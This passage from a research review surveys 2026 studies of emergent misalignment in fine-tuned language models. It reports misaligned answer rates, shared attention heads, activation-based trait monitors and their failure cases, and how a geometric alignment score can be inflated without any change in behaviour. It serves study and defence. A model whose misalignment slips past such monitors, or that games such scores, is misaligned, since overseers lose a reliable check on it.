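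Three models that other researchers had trained on medical, financial and sports advice had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar overlap in the parts of the network that produce the movement. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on each of the three subjects and ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

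Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers helped much less or not at all. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. They also warn that their direction may partly encode the content or style of the answers, since it is the average difference between misaligned and aligned responses, which also differ in wording.

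As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the largest change in a model's activations need not be the most important one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the features that changed most during harmful training. Most of them had no obvious connection to alignment and instead reflected things such as the structure of a prompt or conversation, although features for refusal and empathy weakened.

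Surface properties of the training data can also mimic a change in alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to make misaligned models behave well again almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of response length. With lengths equalized, the rapid recovery no longer held, and models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An offset between the activations for "good" and "bad" responses could reflect the same difference in length.

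### Do the activations give warning?

A direction would be most useful if it revealed a problem before the model misbehaved. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this while fine-tuning four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers first computed an average offset in each original model for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each of these seven directions.

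These movements don't come with a threshold for danger. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained a separate program for each model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers, using four datasets where they had measured that rate directly. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets:

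| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| The main direction of movement among the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |

The persona vector, introduced in earlier work by Runjin Chen and colleagues, is the difference between a model's average activations on responses that show a character trait and on responses that don't. It caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven traits with seven unrelated ones, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. So the choice of directions matters, and a general measure of change doesn't work as well.

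The seven-trait monitor was accurate but rarely early. Of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the misaligned answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. On average, the alarm came 0.4 training steps before the crossing. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, not as advance warning.

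They also ran a kind of test that the Alignment Quality Index lacks, checking whether the monitor merely recognized the subject of the training data. For questions about extreme sports, they paired each dangerous answer with a harmless answer to the same question, and trained separate models on the two kinds. Harmless training also moved the models a long way, and it moved LLaMA 72% as far as dangerous training did. But the monitor still distinguished the dangerous models from the safe ones, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

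The monitors were less reliable on models that differed from those used for calibration. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, a monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration on the larger model's own training runs, it missed 16.4% of them. When training changed all of a model's weights rather than only small added matrices, the original monitors missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints.

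More importantly, the monitor failed when a model was misaligned at the start. It measures change from a starting point that someone has judged safe by other means, so it can't show whether a finished model with an unknown history is aligned.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the original model's activations for the evaluation questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, predicted detailed alignment scores after it. These activations can help to predict which questions will bring out misaligned answers once someone has trained the model badly, but they don't show that the original model was misaligned.

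AI companies already use activations for safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may become less effective at catching problems. The team is developing monitors that inspect activations directly, and it uses activations to investigate what a model was representing when it did something wrong.

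Simple average offsets can be useful for this work. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind. His example is Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could detect it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. These uses of activations concern a particular concept in a particular situation, a more modest goal than scoring a whole model's alignment.

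### Representations like ours

Similarity to human representations is a separate proposed sign of alignment, since it doesn't require parallel offsets or a direction for harm. The experiments that support it in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* used agents that were being taught a person's values.

A human-like representation made the agents' learning safer, but it did not supply the values they learned. An agent learning from someone with cruel preferences might benefit in the same way.

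Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the usual way of measuring similarity, also doesn't show which end of a scale a system favors. Suppose people place theft, gossip and charity at −3, −1 and 3 on a line from harmful to helpful. A model that places them at 3, 1 and −3 has the same distances between them, so its RSA score is 1. A model that places them as people do but chooses harmful actions also scores 1. A high score means that the model groups actions as people do, which could make it easier to train but doesn't show what it has been trained to do.

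### When the score becomes the target

If a geometric score tracked alignment, developers might train models to raise it. The score could then improve without any change in behaviour.

A model's score on the Alignment Quality Index can improve without any change in its outputs. Suppose the average activations for safe and unsafe prompts are 4 units apart along one axis, and the variance within each group is 1 along that axis and 9 in total along all the others. The squared distance divided by the total variance is 16/10, or 1.6. Shrinking all the other axes tenfold reduces their variance to 0.09, and multiplying the weights that read them by ten keeps the model's outputs the same. The ratio rises to 16/1.09, or 14.7. Training wouldn't necessarily produce this rescaling, but the index doesn't penalize it.

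In Zeng and Wang's experiments, however, training for parallel directions improved inference, which they measured separately.

Training against a direction can even make behaviour worse. Nadaf describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction from a model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length reduced them. Drake and Eberstadt think the model learned to compensate. For example, if fitting the training data requires a value of 2 along the persona direction and the researchers keep subtracting 5, the model can learn to produce 7, so the value rises from 2 to 7 when they stop subtracting.

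Nadaf instead removed the direction completely, which makes the value zero whatever the model produces, so training gets no benefit from increasing it. This may explain why the two methods had opposite results, though Drake and Eberstadt used a different model and ran each condition only once.

Editing a model after training did not remove the problem either. In a misaligned model, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weights that write to the activations. The edited weights no longer contained the subspace, but adding the persona direction brought back misalignment as strongly as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions from the edited model's activations, about 97% of them lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Someone who checked only the edited weights would have thought the edit had worked.

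The interventions that did work had side effects. Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a related set of directions in the weights. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but its ability to portray a competent villain on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50 on Nadaf's measure. A random constraint of the same size left that ability intact. A model needs some representation of bad conduct to write a convincing villain, and probably also to recognize bad conduct in what it reads.
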